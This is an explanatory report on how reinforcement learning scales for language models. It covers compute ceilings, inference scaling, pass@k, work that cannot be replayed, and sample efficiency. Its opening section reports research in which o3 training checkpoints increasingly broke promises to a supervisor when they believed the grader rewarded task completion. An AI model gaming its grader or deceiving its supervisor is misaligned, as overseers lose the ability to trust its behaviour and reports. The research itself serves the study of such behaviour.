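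A reward-seeking model and a well-intentioned one behave the same way whenever the grader rewards what the developers want. To tell them apart, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, trained two copies of the same model on different invented documents. One copy learned that its grader rewards finishing the task by any means, while OpenAI's leaders value honesty. The other learned the reverse. Both copies were then given a coding task that they could complete only by breaking a promise to a supervisor. Any difference in their behavior must come from their beliefs about what the grader rewards and what the leaders value.

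Højmark and colleagues, who work at Apollo Research and OpenAI, applied this to successive versions of OpenAI's o3 from a reinforcement learning run without safety training. An early version broke its promise 40% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded finishing the task, and 24% when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. For a late version, the figures were 87% and 9%. The effect of the model's belief about the grader therefore grew from 16 percentage points to 78.

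Across 14 coding tests, later versions were also more likely to follow the grader's supposed style preferences over those of users or developers. When the documents described a conflict between two other parties, such as users and developers, the results changed comparatively little during training. This makes it less likely that later versions were simply more responsive to any document they had read.

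Training on faulty graders makes a model shift further towards the grader's preferences. Højmark and colleagues measured this shift in gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model, and in a copy trained to cheat on tests. It averaged 33 percentage points in the original and 86 in the copy.

The o3 results come from a single training run, and the trend was stronger on some tests than on others. The versions tested had no safety training, so the results also don't show how the released o3 behaves. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) tried the same method on the open model Olmo 3, before and after reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards, and did not find the effect. Reward-seeking is therefore not an automatic result of this kind of training. The two models differ in so many ways that the comparison can't show which difference matters.

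*Physics of RL* hypothesises that more diverse reinforcement learning makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., 2026) introduces a mathematical framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. Researchers can use it to test such hypotheses.

Environment scaling is supposed to work because varied training reinforces whatever is useful in many environments, and the hypothesis relies on the same mechanism. Checking totals earns reward in many environments, but an AI could earn reward in all of them by asking what the grader will check. In the simple mathematical model in *Physics of RL*, reward-seeking comes to dominate even if it is very rare at first, as long as the training is varied enough. More variety is needed when reward-seeking starts out rarer.

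The argument holds only if reinforcing reward-seeking in one environment makes it more likely in the others. If a model learned a separate way of satisfying each grader, training on more varied environments would not favor reward-seeking. Højmark and colleagues' experiment doesn't settle this because it compares early and late versions of a model from one training run and does not vary the number of environments.

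Reward-seeking also complicates the evidence on transfer. All the experiments in new environments used automatically scored tests. A model that has become better at guessing what a grader checks would do better on such tests, but that would not help it in a job without a grader. Adding more graded environments would not necessarily fix this because, as Højmark and colleagues point out, a competent reward-seeker can score as well as a model with the goals its developers intended, so training would not penalise it.

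### From small open models to frontier training

The controlled experiments on transfer used models with at most 32 billion parameters and very little compute. The largest compute budget in He and colleagues' comparison was about 8 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. Barnett and colleagues estimate that DeepSeek-R1's reinforcement learning used almost 8,000 times as much, and the future training they had in mind would use a thousand times as much as DeepSeek-R1's.

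The ranking of worlds, tasks and rollouts by value is the finding most likely to carry over. He et al. found the same order in three model families and with two training algorithms, and they claim only the order, not the exact exponents. The exponent for environments in mathematics rose from 0.38 to 0.43 between the 4B and 14B models, but the margins of error overlap. DeepSeek's V3.2 also improved on unfamiliar tools after training on a wide range of tasks, which is broadly consistent with these results, though that was not a controlled comparison.

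*The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) showed that small runs of a stable training recipe predicted the results of much longer ones. This is a further reason for confidence, but the predictions were about doing more of the same training, so they don't show that transfer to new environments is equally predictable.

The size of the transfer is much less certain. Small models gain a lot from learning basic habits, such as typing a sensible search query, that a frontier model already has. A frontier model might therefore gain less from each new environment than the small models did, or it might gain more because it is better at recognising what two situations have in common. Xi and colleagues found almost the same average transfer at 3 billion and 7 billion parameters, but those sizes are too close to reveal a trend. Nobody can use these experiments to calculate how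 many environments a frontier model would need for each new occupation.

Reward-seeking is the exception. The main evidence for it comes from a frontier model, and the attempt to reproduce it in an open model failed. A developer who looked for this trait only in open models could be wrongly reassured.

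## What more reinforcement learning compute buys

A company can use more compute in its existing environments by letting a model attempt the same tasks more often or at greater length. Scores rise quickly at first, then more slowly, and approach a limit that depends on the model and the training method. Researchers disagree about whether this extra training gives a model new abilities or only makes it more reliable at things it could already do.

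### A curve with a ceiling

Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, used more than 400,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by a single AI chip) to measure how scores depend on compute. Most of their runs trained a model with 8 billion parameters on the same set of about 53,000 maths problems, over and over. They kept back 1,000 of the problems, and every 100 training steps the model tried each of these 16 times. Its average pass rate followed an S-shaped curve:

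R_C − R₀ = (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

Here C is the compute spent so far, R_C is the pass rate at that point, and R₀ is the pass rate at the start. A is the *ceiling*, which the pass rate approaches but never exceeds. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its total gain, and B sets how steep the curve is.

For their finished recipe, Khatri and colleagues estimated a ceiling of 61%, a C_mid of 2,542 GPU-hours and a B of 1.92. Suppose, for illustration, that the model starts at 30%, so it can gain at most 31 points. After 2,542 GPU-hours it has gained half of that and passes 45.5% of the time. Doubling the compute adds 9 points, bringing it to 54.5%. A second doubling adds 4.5 points, for 59.0%, and a third adds 1.4, for 60.4%. Any further compute would add at most another 0.6 points.

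The curve is useful because developers can estimate it early. In the longest run, Khatri and colleagues fitted it to the first 50,000 GPU-hours, and it correctly predicted performance over the next 50,000. A power law, which researchers normally fit to pretraining, was fitted to the same first half and predicted that the model would eventually solve every problem, but the pass rate levelled off near 65%.

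The formula's ceiling applies only to a fixed model and fixed training data. New environments would change the data and might raise the ceiling. The study's closest test of this added programming problems to the maths problems, and the ceiling for maths stayed the same within the margin of error. The test covered only one extra field and one small model, so it is weak evidence of what thousands of environments would do.

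### What raises the ceiling

Some changes to the training recipe raise the ceiling on a model's performance, while others only help the model approach that ceiling with less compute. Developers "cannot fix a low-ceiling recipe by training for longer", according to a 2026 presentation of *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*.

The table shows the estimated ceilings for some of the larger runs. Three repeats of the same run suggested a margin of error of about two points.

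| Run | Ceiling |
|---|---|
| 8B model, finished recipe | 61.0% |
| Attempts of up to 32,000 tokens instead of 14,000 | 64.5% |
| 2,048 attempts per update instead of 768 | 64.5% |
| Llama 4 Scout, a much larger model | 71.0% |

The larger model also overtook the small one with a sixth of the reinforcement learning compute. Longer attempts and bigger batches slow learning at first. With the same illustrative start of 30%, the run with longer attempts would score 36% after 5,000 GPU-hours, compared with 54% for the ordinary run. After 50,000 GPU-hours it would be ahead, at 63% to 61%, so a developer who compared the two only in a short experiment would pick the one that does worse in the long run.

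Numerical precision made a surprisingly large difference. The software that generates attempts and the software that updates the weights calculate slightly different probabilities for the same token, which disturbs training. When Khatri and colleagues did the last layer's calculations at higher precision, the ceiling rose from 52% to 61%. Replacing the formula that turns advantages into weight updates also raised it a good deal. It made little difference how they scaled the advantages, or whether they filled a batch of fixed size with more problems or more attempts per problem.

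The paper and the 2026 presentation are less consistent about two other changes: sending new weights immediately to the chips that generate attempts, and dropping problems that the model already solved at least 90% of the time. Both changes raise the ceiling according to parts of the paper, but the presentation lists them only as gains in speed.

Khatri and colleagues also started from the finished recipe and undid one improvement at a time. Every version reached about the same ceiling, including those with the old update formula or the lower precision. The remaining improvements seem to make up for the missing one, so a change that adds nine points to a weak recipe may add nothing to a strong one.

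### Why progress can still look steady

AI companies describe steadier gains than a curve with a ceiling would suggest. Amodei told the Dwarkesh Podcast that scores in maths contests rise log-linearly with training, and that Anthropic finds the same on "a wide variety of RL tasks". In a log-linear trend, each tenfold increase in training adds roughly the same number of points. Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026) describes log-linear gains over thousands of training steps in mathematics and programming. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026) shows log-linear gains on the training tasks and smooth improvement on tasks the model had not practised.

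The middle of an S-curve is close to a straight line when the horizontal axis is logarithmic, and the model makes most of its progress there. Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* gives examples from a related kind of scaling, where straight lines on charts of maths and programming scores turn out to be the middles of S-curves once the axis is long enough. A trend that has been straight so far could therefore still reach a ceiling, and the straight line doesn't show how far away that ceiling is.

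The length of the straight stretch depends on B. Taking a model from 20% to 80% of its total gain requires 16^(1/B) times as much compute. With Khatri and colleagues' B of 1.92, that is only about four times as much, while OpenAI's published charts are straight over at least a hundredfold increase in compute.

Part of the explanation may be that companies change the conditions during a long run. Microsoft AI began with attempts of up to 8,000 tokens and kept doubling the limit until it reached 128,000. When a better pretrained model became available, the team trained it on about a million successful attempts from the earlier run and continued the run with that model. The team also kept discarding problems that had become too easy or were still too hard. Khatri and colleagues found that longer attempts and a stronger starting model both raise the ceiling. A company that makes such changes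 before one S-curve flattens can move to a higher one, and the combined results will look like one long line. Amodei's observation and the ceiling can then both be correct, with the steady gains coming from continual improvements as well as compute.

Even if scores keep rising linearly with the logarithm of compute, each further gain costs more than the last. If every ten-point gain costs ten times as much as the one before, and the last cost $10 million, the next will cost $100 million and the one after that $1 billion.

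### How much of the gain comes from longer thinking

Reasoning training makes models write much longer chains of thought, which improves their answers. Part of the gain from this training therefore requires extra compute every time somebody uses the model. Toby Ord tried to measure that part from public data in *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling* (2025).

Ord compared a reasoning model, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7, with the October 2024 version of Sonnet 3.5, which he assumed it was built on. For each benchmark, he plotted the reasoning model's scores against the number of tokens it wrote and drew a trend line through them. The older model's score fell slightly below this line. The vertical gap is the gain from training at the same length of thinking, and the rise along the rest of the line is the gain from longer thinking.

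| Benchmark | Gain at equal length | Gain from longer thinking | Share from longer thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH level 5 | 6 points | 28 points | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 9 points | 15 points | 63% |
| OTIS Mock AIME | 4 points | 45 points | 92% |

On the MATH problems, the reasoning model used up to 30 times as many tokens. The results come from a single pair of models whose relationship is a guess, though Ord points out that if Sonnet 3.7 started from something better, training contributed even less. Even with this split, training was important, because an untrained model can't make good use of 30 times as many tokens. Ord agrees that training made the long chains of thought productive. His point is that a company pays for training once but keeps paying for long answers.

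*How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* (Ord, 2025) compares the returns to reinforcement learning compute with the returns to letting a model think longer. It uses two charts of AIME scores from OpenAI's announcement of o1, each covering about a hundredfold increase in compute. A hundred times more thinking raised the model's score from roughly 20% to 80%, while a hundred times more reinforcement learning raised it from about 33% to 66%. The second line is about half as steep, so the same improvement takes twice as many tenfold increases in training as in thinking. Ord concludes that 10 times more training improves scores about as much as 3 times more thinking, and 10,000 times more training about as much as 100 times more thinking.

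Later models fit this rate fairly well. OpenAI trained o3 with about ten times as much reinforcement learning compute as o1, and o3 needed about a third as many tokens to reach the same score. GPT-5 improved on o3 by a similar factor on two other benchmarks. That would fit another tenfold increase in reinforcement learning compute, but OpenAI hasn't published how much it used.

Ord concluded that cheap gains from reinforcement learning were nearly over. When reinforcement learning costs 1% as much as pretraining, increasing it tenfold raises the total training bill by less than a tenth. Once the two cost the same, a tenfold increase multiplies the bill by 5.5. xAI suggested in July 2025 that its Grok 4 had reached that point. Ord expected perhaps one or two more jumps from 10 or 100 times more compute. He estimated that a gain as large as the step from one numbered GPT model to the next would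 take a millionfold increase, which nobody can afford.

Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* replies that models use more tokens partly because they do bigger jobs. Suppose a model uses one million tokens on a job that takes a person an hour, and a newer model uses ten million on a job that takes ten hours. Both the model's bill and the cost of hiring the person are ten times higher, so the model's cost relative to the person's is unchanged. On this view, only a rise in that relative cost is worrying. The post says that most progress in 2025 probably came without such a rise, with exceptions such as gold-medal results at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Its data are invented for illustration, so this claim is untested.

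This reply doesn't apply to Ord's three benchmarks, because an exam question stays the same size however long a model thinks about it. It applies more to the office and software tasks that companies now train on. Another weakness of the exchange rate is that longer thinking eventually stops helping. If training raises the level of performance at which that happens, the older model can't match the newer one by thinking longer.

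Developers can also train models to think more briefly, so the compute used for each answer doesn't have to rise throughout training. Meta rewarded Muse Spark for correct answers but penalised long thinking. On problems like those in the AIME, the model first improved by thinking longer, then learned to solve problems with far fewer tokens, and then lengthened its solutions again to reach higher scores.

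### What a pass or a fail can teach

How little information a pass-or-fail grade contains depends on the pass rate. An outcome with probability p carries −log₂ p bits, so an unlikely result tells the model more than an expected one. Averaging over passes and failures gives the most that one attempt can teach:

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

At a pass rate of 50%, a pass and a failure each carry one bit, which is the highest possible average per attempt. At 2%, a pass carries 5.6 bits but happens only once in 50 attempts, while a failure carries just 0.03 bits. The average is 0.02 × 5.64 + 0.98 × 0.029, or about 0.14 bits. The average is the same at 98%, where the rare failures are the informative results.

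Pretraining gives a model far more information per token than reinforcement learning does. In *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AIGI), Ord estimates that a model gains at most 16 bits per token early in pretraining and about 3 bits per token for most of it, but at most one bit from an entire graded attempt in reinforcement learning.

Yet models can learn quickly from these grades. DeepSeek-R1-Zero improved greatly on the AIME after about 5.3 million scored attempts. If each grade had carried a full bit, together they would have held only about 660 kilobytes of information.

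*How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026), a self-described speculative blog post, suggests that the few bits reinforcement learning supplies are enough because they all concern success at the task. Most of what a model learns from predicting text, such as which of two synonyms an author chose, has no effect on whether a solution works. The post points out that training a model to imitate its own successful attempts, token by token, works less well than reinforcement learning, even though imitation supplies much more information. Strong gains can appear within ten updates of reinforcement learning, which never happens in pretraining.

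A pretrained model also has little left to learn before it can do the task, since picking the best of 1,000 approaches it already knows takes only about ten bits of information. The same post uses this to explain why older game-playing agents, which started with random weights, needed huge amounts of practice. It also explains why companies add *mid-training*, a stage of text prediction on examples that resemble the later tasks. Mid-training raises the pass rate enough for grades to be informative and reduces how much reinforcement learning has to change.

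Growth in the length of attempts explains the slow returns on OpenAI's charts better than the shortage of information that Ord links to them. A constant shortage can't explain them, because if every gain took 10,000 times as much compute, the line would shift sideways on a logarithmic axis but stay just as steep. If the length of attempts grows in proportion to the number of updates, a hundred times more compute allows only ten times as many updates, which halves the slope. R1-Zero's solutions did grow much longer during training.

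### New ability or better odds

If reinforcement learning works by selecting among approaches a model already has, it may not add any ability. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* by comparing models before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and problems with images. They gave the models many attempts at each problem and measured *pass@k*, the share of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts.

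Models trained with reinforcement learning did better with one attempt per problem, but the original models overtook them when both had tens or hundreds of attempts. On the Minerva maths benchmark, an original model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more problems than its trained version when each had 128 attempts. In another experiment, training raised the single-attempt score on the practice problems from 26.1% to 42.5%, but reduced the share solved within 256 attempts.

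Training can raise a model's average success rate while reducing the number of problems it can solve. For example, a model might initially solve one problem in 10% of attempts and another in 2%, an average of 6%. With 256 attempts at each, it would almost certainly solve both. If training then raises the first rate to 90% and lowers the second to zero, the average rises to 45%, but the model can no longer solve the second problem, however many attempts it gets.

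Lucky guesses don't explain the result. Yue and colleagues took the hardest problems that each model had answered correctly in a school maths benchmark and read its solutions. The untrained model had at least one properly reasoned solution for 24 of 25 problems, and the trained model had one for 23 of 25. The pattern was the same in programming, where a solution is very unlikely to pass all the tests by chance. The untrained model also assigned high probability to the trained model's solutions, which suggests that it could have written them. By contrast, a model that learned from a stronger model's written solutions beat its original version at every number of attempts.

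Yue and colleagues limited their conclusion to current methods. They thought better exploration, more training or tasks with many rounds of interaction might produce new abilities, and they left open whether a much longer run would overtake the original model.

Khatri and colleagues summarise another 2025 study, ProRL, which reports that longer training did produce solution strategies beyond the original model's abilities. The study trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for about 2,000 steps on a mixture of reasoning tasks. To keep the model's attempts varied and its training stable, the study used several measures, including occasional resets and a penalty for drifting from a reference model. The penalty alone probably doesn't explain the result, because Yue and colleagues tried a similar one and it made pass@128 much worse. The model was also very small, so it may have had more left to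 learn than the larger ones.

In 2026, *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* argued against Yue and colleagues' conclusion. The same year, Meta found that pass@1 and pass@16 on Muse Spark's training tasks both grew log-linearly, and took this as a sign that the model had become more reliable without losing variety. This is encouraging because it comes from a large modern run, but 16 attempts are too few to settle the question, since the untrained models in the earlier study often pulled ahead only after tens or hundreds of attempts. Short runs on a narrow set of problems clearly can reduce what a model is able to solve, but the evidence doesn't support the stronger claim that reinforcement learning can never add anything.

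For long tasks, the distinction matters less. Suppose a job takes 200 steps, and a model gets each one right 95% of the time and can't recover from mistakes. It will finish about one job in 28,000, so even 1,000 attempts would probably all fail. If training raises the success rate per step to 99.5%, the model will finish 37% of jobs, even though it could already do every step before the training. Training only on the full job can't produce this improvement, because a model learns nothing from a task it never completes. Developers would need to start with shorter tasks or give credit for partial progress.

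## Work that cannot be rehearsed, and how much data models need

Shorter tasks and partial credit help only if a model can attempt the work repeatedly from the same starting point, and much work can't be repeated this way. In a Dwarkesh Podcast essay, Dwarkesh Patel argues that being able to replay work, which he calls being "grindable", matters as much as being able to check the result. Some work is easy to check but hard to replay. For example, it's easy to see whether an agent bought the right lamp from an online shop, but a thousand agents can't all buy the last one in stock.

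### A repository, a shop and a business

| | Code repository | Live shopping site | New business |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reset | Copy the files again | Cancel the order, though the shop keeps a record of it | Impossible |
| Parallel attempts | Thousands, on identical copies | Few, because sites detect and block bots | None from the same starting point |
| Delay before the result | Seconds or minutes, while tests run | Minutes for an order, days for a delivery | Months or years |
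| Response of the world | None | Stock and prices change, and the shop may block the agent | Customers, staff and competitors all react |

To use GRPO to train a model to found businesses, a developer would need about 16 copies of the same company, started in the same town on the same day with the same money, and would wait years for the scores. A real company gives only one outcome, and nobody can rerun it to find out which of the founder's thousands of decisions mattered. Patel groups winning court cases, trading and election campaigns with founding a business. He adds that learning in a changing world without resets is a well-known open problem in reinforcement learning.

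Simulators can imitate some of the world's responses. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a benchmark of long computer tasks, sends the agent new emails and chat messages while it works. In one task, the agent is filing an expense claim when an email arrives that changes what it has to do. A simulated user answers the agent's questions, but only from facts that the benchmark's developers wrote down in advance. An agent can learn from this to check its inbox and to ask when something is unclear, but it can't learn anything about customers that the developers didn't already know.

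### Whether computer use still lags behind coding

Patel's main evidence is that models have learned computer use (operating ordinary programs and websites through the screen) more slowly than coding, although results in both are easy to check. He blames the difficulty of replaying live websites. He also mentions that models see less good visual material in pretraining, and that an hour of video fills about a million tokens of context.

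The lag on short tasks had disappeared by mid-2026. Amodei said on the Dwarkesh Podcast in February that scores on OSWorld, the predecessor of *OSWorld 2.0*, had risen from perhaps 15% to 65–70% in a little over a year. In June, R&D World (2026) listed Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 at 85% on a corrected version of OSWorld and 88% on Terminal-Bench 2.1, which tests command-line work.

The typical OSWorld task takes a person about two minutes, while the median task in *OSWorld 2.0* takes 1.6 hours. Claude Opus 4.8, the best model when the newer benchmark was released, completed only 20.6% of its tasks. Opus 4.7, a slightly older model, had already rebuilt a program that Epoch AI thought would take an engineer at least two weeks. This is only one success, but it suggests that models were much better at long coding tasks than at long computer-use tasks.

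Scores have risen quickly since then:

| Model, 2026 | Computer use, partial score | Coding |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, September | 72.6% (OSWorld 2.0, offline tasks) | 57.9% (Terminal-Bench 4.0) |
| Claude Fable 5.2, November | 89.3% (OSWorld 2.1, offline tasks) | 69.9% (FrontierSWE v2), 49.1% (FrontierCode 2.0) |

The figures come from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* and Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*. The tests differ in difficulty and the computer-use scores give credit for unfinished work, so the figures don't show that computer use has overtaken coding. Epoch AI explains that the partial score is the average share of a task's checkpoints that the agent satisfies, while full completion requires all of them. On a version with modified tasks and grading, Steel.dev lists Claude Fable 5.1 with a partial score of 77.9% but only 41.7% of tasks completed. An expense claim with the wrong amount might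 earn most of the points, but an employer would still reject it.

Models still do better at coding on tests that require complete success. Snorkel AI reports a pass rate of 46.9% for Fable 5.2 on Agents' Last Exam, a set of long professional tasks, and 65.8% on Terminal-Bench 4.1. The tests also differ in difficulty, so the 19-point difference is only a rough guide. The gap between computer use and coding has shrunk a lot since June, but it probably remains for long jobs that have to be entirely right.

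### What better clones have contributed

Patel expected rapid progress in computer use once AI could build accurate clones of websites and programs by itself. Coding agents can now do much of this cheaply. Chae, Park and Ritter (2026), in *Safe and Scalable Web Agent Learning via Recreated Websites*, used a coding agent to clone 149 websites from screenshots, at an average cost of $3.60 and 83.5 minutes per site. A commercial imitation costs about $20,000. The cheap clones are rougher. When graduate students tried a small sample, about 90% of the functions worked, but the automatic graders were right only 76% of the time. Training on the clones still raised a 4-billion-parameter model's success rate on unfamiliar sites from 7.9% to 13.9%.

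Those test sites were imitations too. Kar, Bachmann and colleagues (2026), in *Weblica*, tested whether the skill carries over to live websites. They had a coding agent invent about 2,800 small sites, on subjects from banking to yoga studios, and trained an 8-billion-parameter model on most of them. Its success rate on new imitation sites rose from 56.9% to 70.6%, and its average on three benchmarks of live websites rose from 24.8% to 35.6%, so most of the improvement carried over. Some of the improvement came from an earlier stage, in which the model learned to copy 51,700 successful attempts by a larger model. The invented sites worked better than recordings of real ones on two of the three live benchmarks.

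For frontier models, the evidence is circumstantial. Computer-use scores rose while companies were buying clones, but in their announcements the companies don't separate the effect of clones from that of other changes. *OSWorld 2.0* uses 31 imitation websites because live ones change their layouts and block bots. High scores are therefore good evidence of skill with software that developers can copy, but weaker evidence of skill on live sites.

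Clones may not have been the only thing missing. In *OSWorld 2.0*, agents were mostly competent at clicking and coding, but failed because they forgot constraints, missed messages that arrived during the task, guessed instead of asking the user, and skipped the final check. They spent less than 7% of their effort on finding and fixing their own mistakes. These problems arise in long tasks generally, and a more accurate copy of Gmail would not fix them unless the tasks also gave the agent practice at handling them.

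### How much less data people need

Replayability would matter much less if models could learn from a few attempts. In an earlier Dwarkesh Podcast essay, Patel compares the *sample efficiency* of people and models, meaning how little data they need to reach a given level of skill. He estimates that a person hears and reads about 2,000 words an hour, or about 200 million by adulthood, while frontier models train on tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's 45 trillion tokens are about 225,000 times the person's total, and the largest datasets in Patel's range would be more than a million times that total.

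Some of this extra data goes toward covering more subjects. Amodei points out that a model has more information about samurai, baseball and electronics than he does, so the ratio exaggerates how much data each subject takes. But Patel gives examples of single skills for which machines also need far more data than people. A teenager learns to drive in about 20 hours. Even if the 16 years of everyday experience before that count as training data, Patel estimates that Waymo and Tesla have needed at least a thousand times as much. People can learn to operate a robot arm by remote control within hours, while robots trained on millions of hours of demonstrations still can't do complex, open-ended work.

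Amodei argued that models' extra training data may make up for the evolved brain that people inherit. Patel replies that the human genome is too small to store what a frontier model stores in its weights. He gives its size as 3 gigabytes, but at two bits for each of its three billion letters it is only about 750 megabytes, while a frontier model takes up terabytes. He thinks evolution more likely found good settings and objectives for learning, and that the learning happens during a person's life. His argument is convincing about stored knowledge, but it also means that evolution may well explain the gap in data, by having found a better way to learn that fits in the genome. That would be good news for people looking for new training ideas.

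Patel also points out that evolution can't explain why a model needs so much data for each additional skill after pretraining. He says that hundreds of experts may supply examples and grading criteria to teach a model a single skill, while an educated person doesn't need a hundred professors to learn another programming language.

Another objection is that people learn from much more than words. Patel accepts that sights, sounds and other sensations might bring a person's total to tens or hundreds of billions of tokens. At 100 billion, DeepSeek's model would have had only 450 times as much data, so this objection could remove most of the gap. He answers that blind and deaf people get much less of this input but are just as intelligent. This is a strong answer for any one sense, but blind people still learn a lot from touch, movement and hearing. Patel also claims that deaf people take in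 far fewer than 200 million words, which is more doubtful, at least for those who grow up among fluent signers.

### Learning within a session

Amodei prefers to look at how efficiently a finished model learns from its context. The best recent evidence on this comes from ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar interactive games in which the player has to work out the rules by acting. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9%, up from 7.8% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. On 96% of levels, it used its actions more efficiently than the human baseline. A model can therefore learn some new things as quickly as a person does, even if its training took vastly more data than a person needs. The games are small and give feedback quickly, so the result is weaker evidence about learning a job over six months.

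Patel replies that context is an inefficient place to store what a model learns. Llama 3 70B, an older Meta model, stores about 320 kilobytes for every token in its context. Its weights store an average of only 0.075 bits per training token, about 35 million times less. A million tokens of context would take 320 gigabytes of memory. Newer designs need less, but whatever the model has learned in context still disappears with it unless developers can move it into the weights.

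He also suspects that practice on short tasks doesn't prepare models for long ones, because Amodei mentioned that models trained on short contexts can get worse on longer ones. Later results weaken this worry about context. GPT-6 Astra scored 96.3% on a test of finding the right passage among eight similar ones in up to a million tokens of text, compared with 73.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. But finding a passage is much easier than learning a job.

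### Why larger models would not close the gap

Larger models learn more from each token, and the human brain is larger than any current model. Patel counts about 100 trillion synapses in the brain and roughly 5 trillion parameters in a frontier model. He argues that even unlimited growth wouldn't be enough, using the Chinchilla scaling law, which DeepMind researchers published in 2022:

L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

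L is the loss, which measures how badly the model predicts text. N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that no model can avoid, the second term is the loss from too few parameters, and the third is the loss from too little data. A and B are constants, and the fitted exponents are a = 0.34 and b = 0.28.

Training compute is roughly proportional to N × D. For a fixed amount of compute, the loss is lowest when moving a little compute from data to parameters, or the other way round, makes no difference. This happens when:

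a × A/N^a = b × B/D^b

The parameter term is then b/a times the data term, and together they come to (1 + b/a) × B/D^b. An infinitely large model has no parameter term. It can therefore reach the same loss with a smaller amount of data, D′, for which:

B/D′^b = (1 + b/a) × B/D^b

D/D′ = (1 + b/a)^(1/b) = 1.82^3.57 ≈ 8.5

Unlimited parameters would cut the data needed by a factor of about 8.5, which Patel rounds to 10. A model 20 times larger, with as many parameters as the brain has synapses, would cut it by a factor of about 4.5. The exact exponents matter little. If a stays at 0.34, the saving can't exceed a factor of e^(1/a), or about 19, whatever the value of b.

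The calculation assumes that the original model had the best balance of parameters and data. Companies often train a smaller model on more data because it will be cheaper to run, and such a model has more to gain from extra parameters. If it was trained on ten times the ideal amount of data for its size, unlimited parameters would cut the data it needs by a factor of about 29. If the original model used 45 trillion tokens, the larger one would still need nearly 8,000 tokens for every word a person takes in.

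The formula also assumes that the training method stays the same, that all tokens are equally useful, and that the pattern continues far beyond the models the researchers tested. It doesn't cover reinforcement learning or learning within a session. It measures performance by text prediction, which people do poorly, so there is no level of loss at which to compare a person with a model. The derivation is still strong evidence that size alone won't make ordinary pretraining as efficient as a person. Patel's conclusion that people are on a different scaling curve is plausible, but nobody has measured a person's curve.

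### When the inefficiency is affordable

A company may not care how much data a model needs to learn a skill if enough customers use that skill. Patel imagines a person who must read every public GitHub repository before becoming a competent programmer. Nobody would pay for that education, because the person would be old by the end and could then work on only one project at a time. A model can do the reading in parallel, and the company can run as many copies as it likes.

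Suppose a skill costs $4 million to train, including the tasks and the compute. That is 4 cents per use if customers use it 100 million times, but $4,000 per use if one laboratory needs it 1,000 times, and hiring a person is then probably cheaper. Like Patel's biologist, the laboratory needs a model that can pick up the skill within a session.

The share of work common enough to justify training a model on it depends on how often people's jobs involve something new. Patel thinks even software engineers regularly face problems far from anything in the training data, and he would bet that demand for engineers will be higher in 2028 than it was in 2026. Spreading the cost across many customers makes a large supply of practice affordable, but no number of customers can create a thousand replays of the same election.

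### Whether skill spreads to work nobody can check

If practice on checkable work also improves other work, companies don't need to replay elections. Amodei said on the Dwarkesh Podcast that this is already happening to a substantial degree, which is why he is almost sure that models will master work that is hard to check. He gave no measurements. Patel asked why Amodei still emphasised checkable tasks so much if models generalise so well. Amodei answered that success isn't all or nothing. He worries that models might learn all checkable work and apply much of that skill elsewhere, but still be unable to do some work that is hard to check.

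They discussed Patel's video editors, who spend months learning what he and his audience like. Patel said that language models choose clips about 70% as well as he wants, and that he can't coach them as he would an employee. Amodei expects that a model good at using computers will do this job by studying earlier interviews, past edits and the audience's reactions, and by asking the staff questions. In February 2026 he guessed, with about even odds, that this was one to three years away.

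Newer evidence comes from the Remote Labor Index, in which people judge whether a client would accept a model's work on real freelance projects, such as design and video. Anthropic reports 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2, compared with 17.9% for Fable 5.1. Models are clearly improving fast at work that a simple program can't score. It is less clear whether the improvement spread from training on checkable tasks, because companies also train on professional work directly, often with another model as the judge. A cleaner test would be to train a model only on tasks with automatic checks and have experts compare its other work from before and after the training, without knowing which was which.

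### Practice that only the world can supply

Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, argues against the idea that automated AI researchers, working inside a data centre, could quickly produce an AI that is superhuman at everything. He thinks the data needed to learn most work doesn't exist, so even a learner thousands of times more efficient would have nothing to learn from. The internet contains plenty of advice about raising money for a company, but hardly any complete records of people doing it. Programming is the exception because the code is itself the work. Reed guesses that without the internet, reaching today's coding ability would have taken tens of billions of hours of human labour, and he believes most other jobs are in that position.

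Reed doesn't think simulation can fill the gap. A simulator's developers need to know what success looks like, and automatic checks can mislead even in software. He says maintainers would reject almost half of the SWE-bench solutions that automatic graders accept. His deeper reason, which comes from the economist Friedrich Hayek, is that customers' preferences become known only when customers choose, so nobody can put them into a simulator beforehand. Reed compares this to the board game Twilight Imperium, where the other players usually make his weeks of detailed planning useless within five minutes.

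The argument is convincing about facts that depend on other people's choices, but less so about skill. Nobody, however intelligent, can predict exactly how many customers will buy a product that nobody has seen. But some people succeed in raising money for their first company without having practised, using what they have read and what they know about other people. Reed also doubts that researchers could judge a new learning method without a wide range of real problems to test it on. However, DeepMind's AdA learned to adapt to unfamiliar games by practising entirely in simulation, and ARC-AGI-3, where GPT-6 Astra succeeded a few months after Reed wrote, tests the same kind of ability in a language model.

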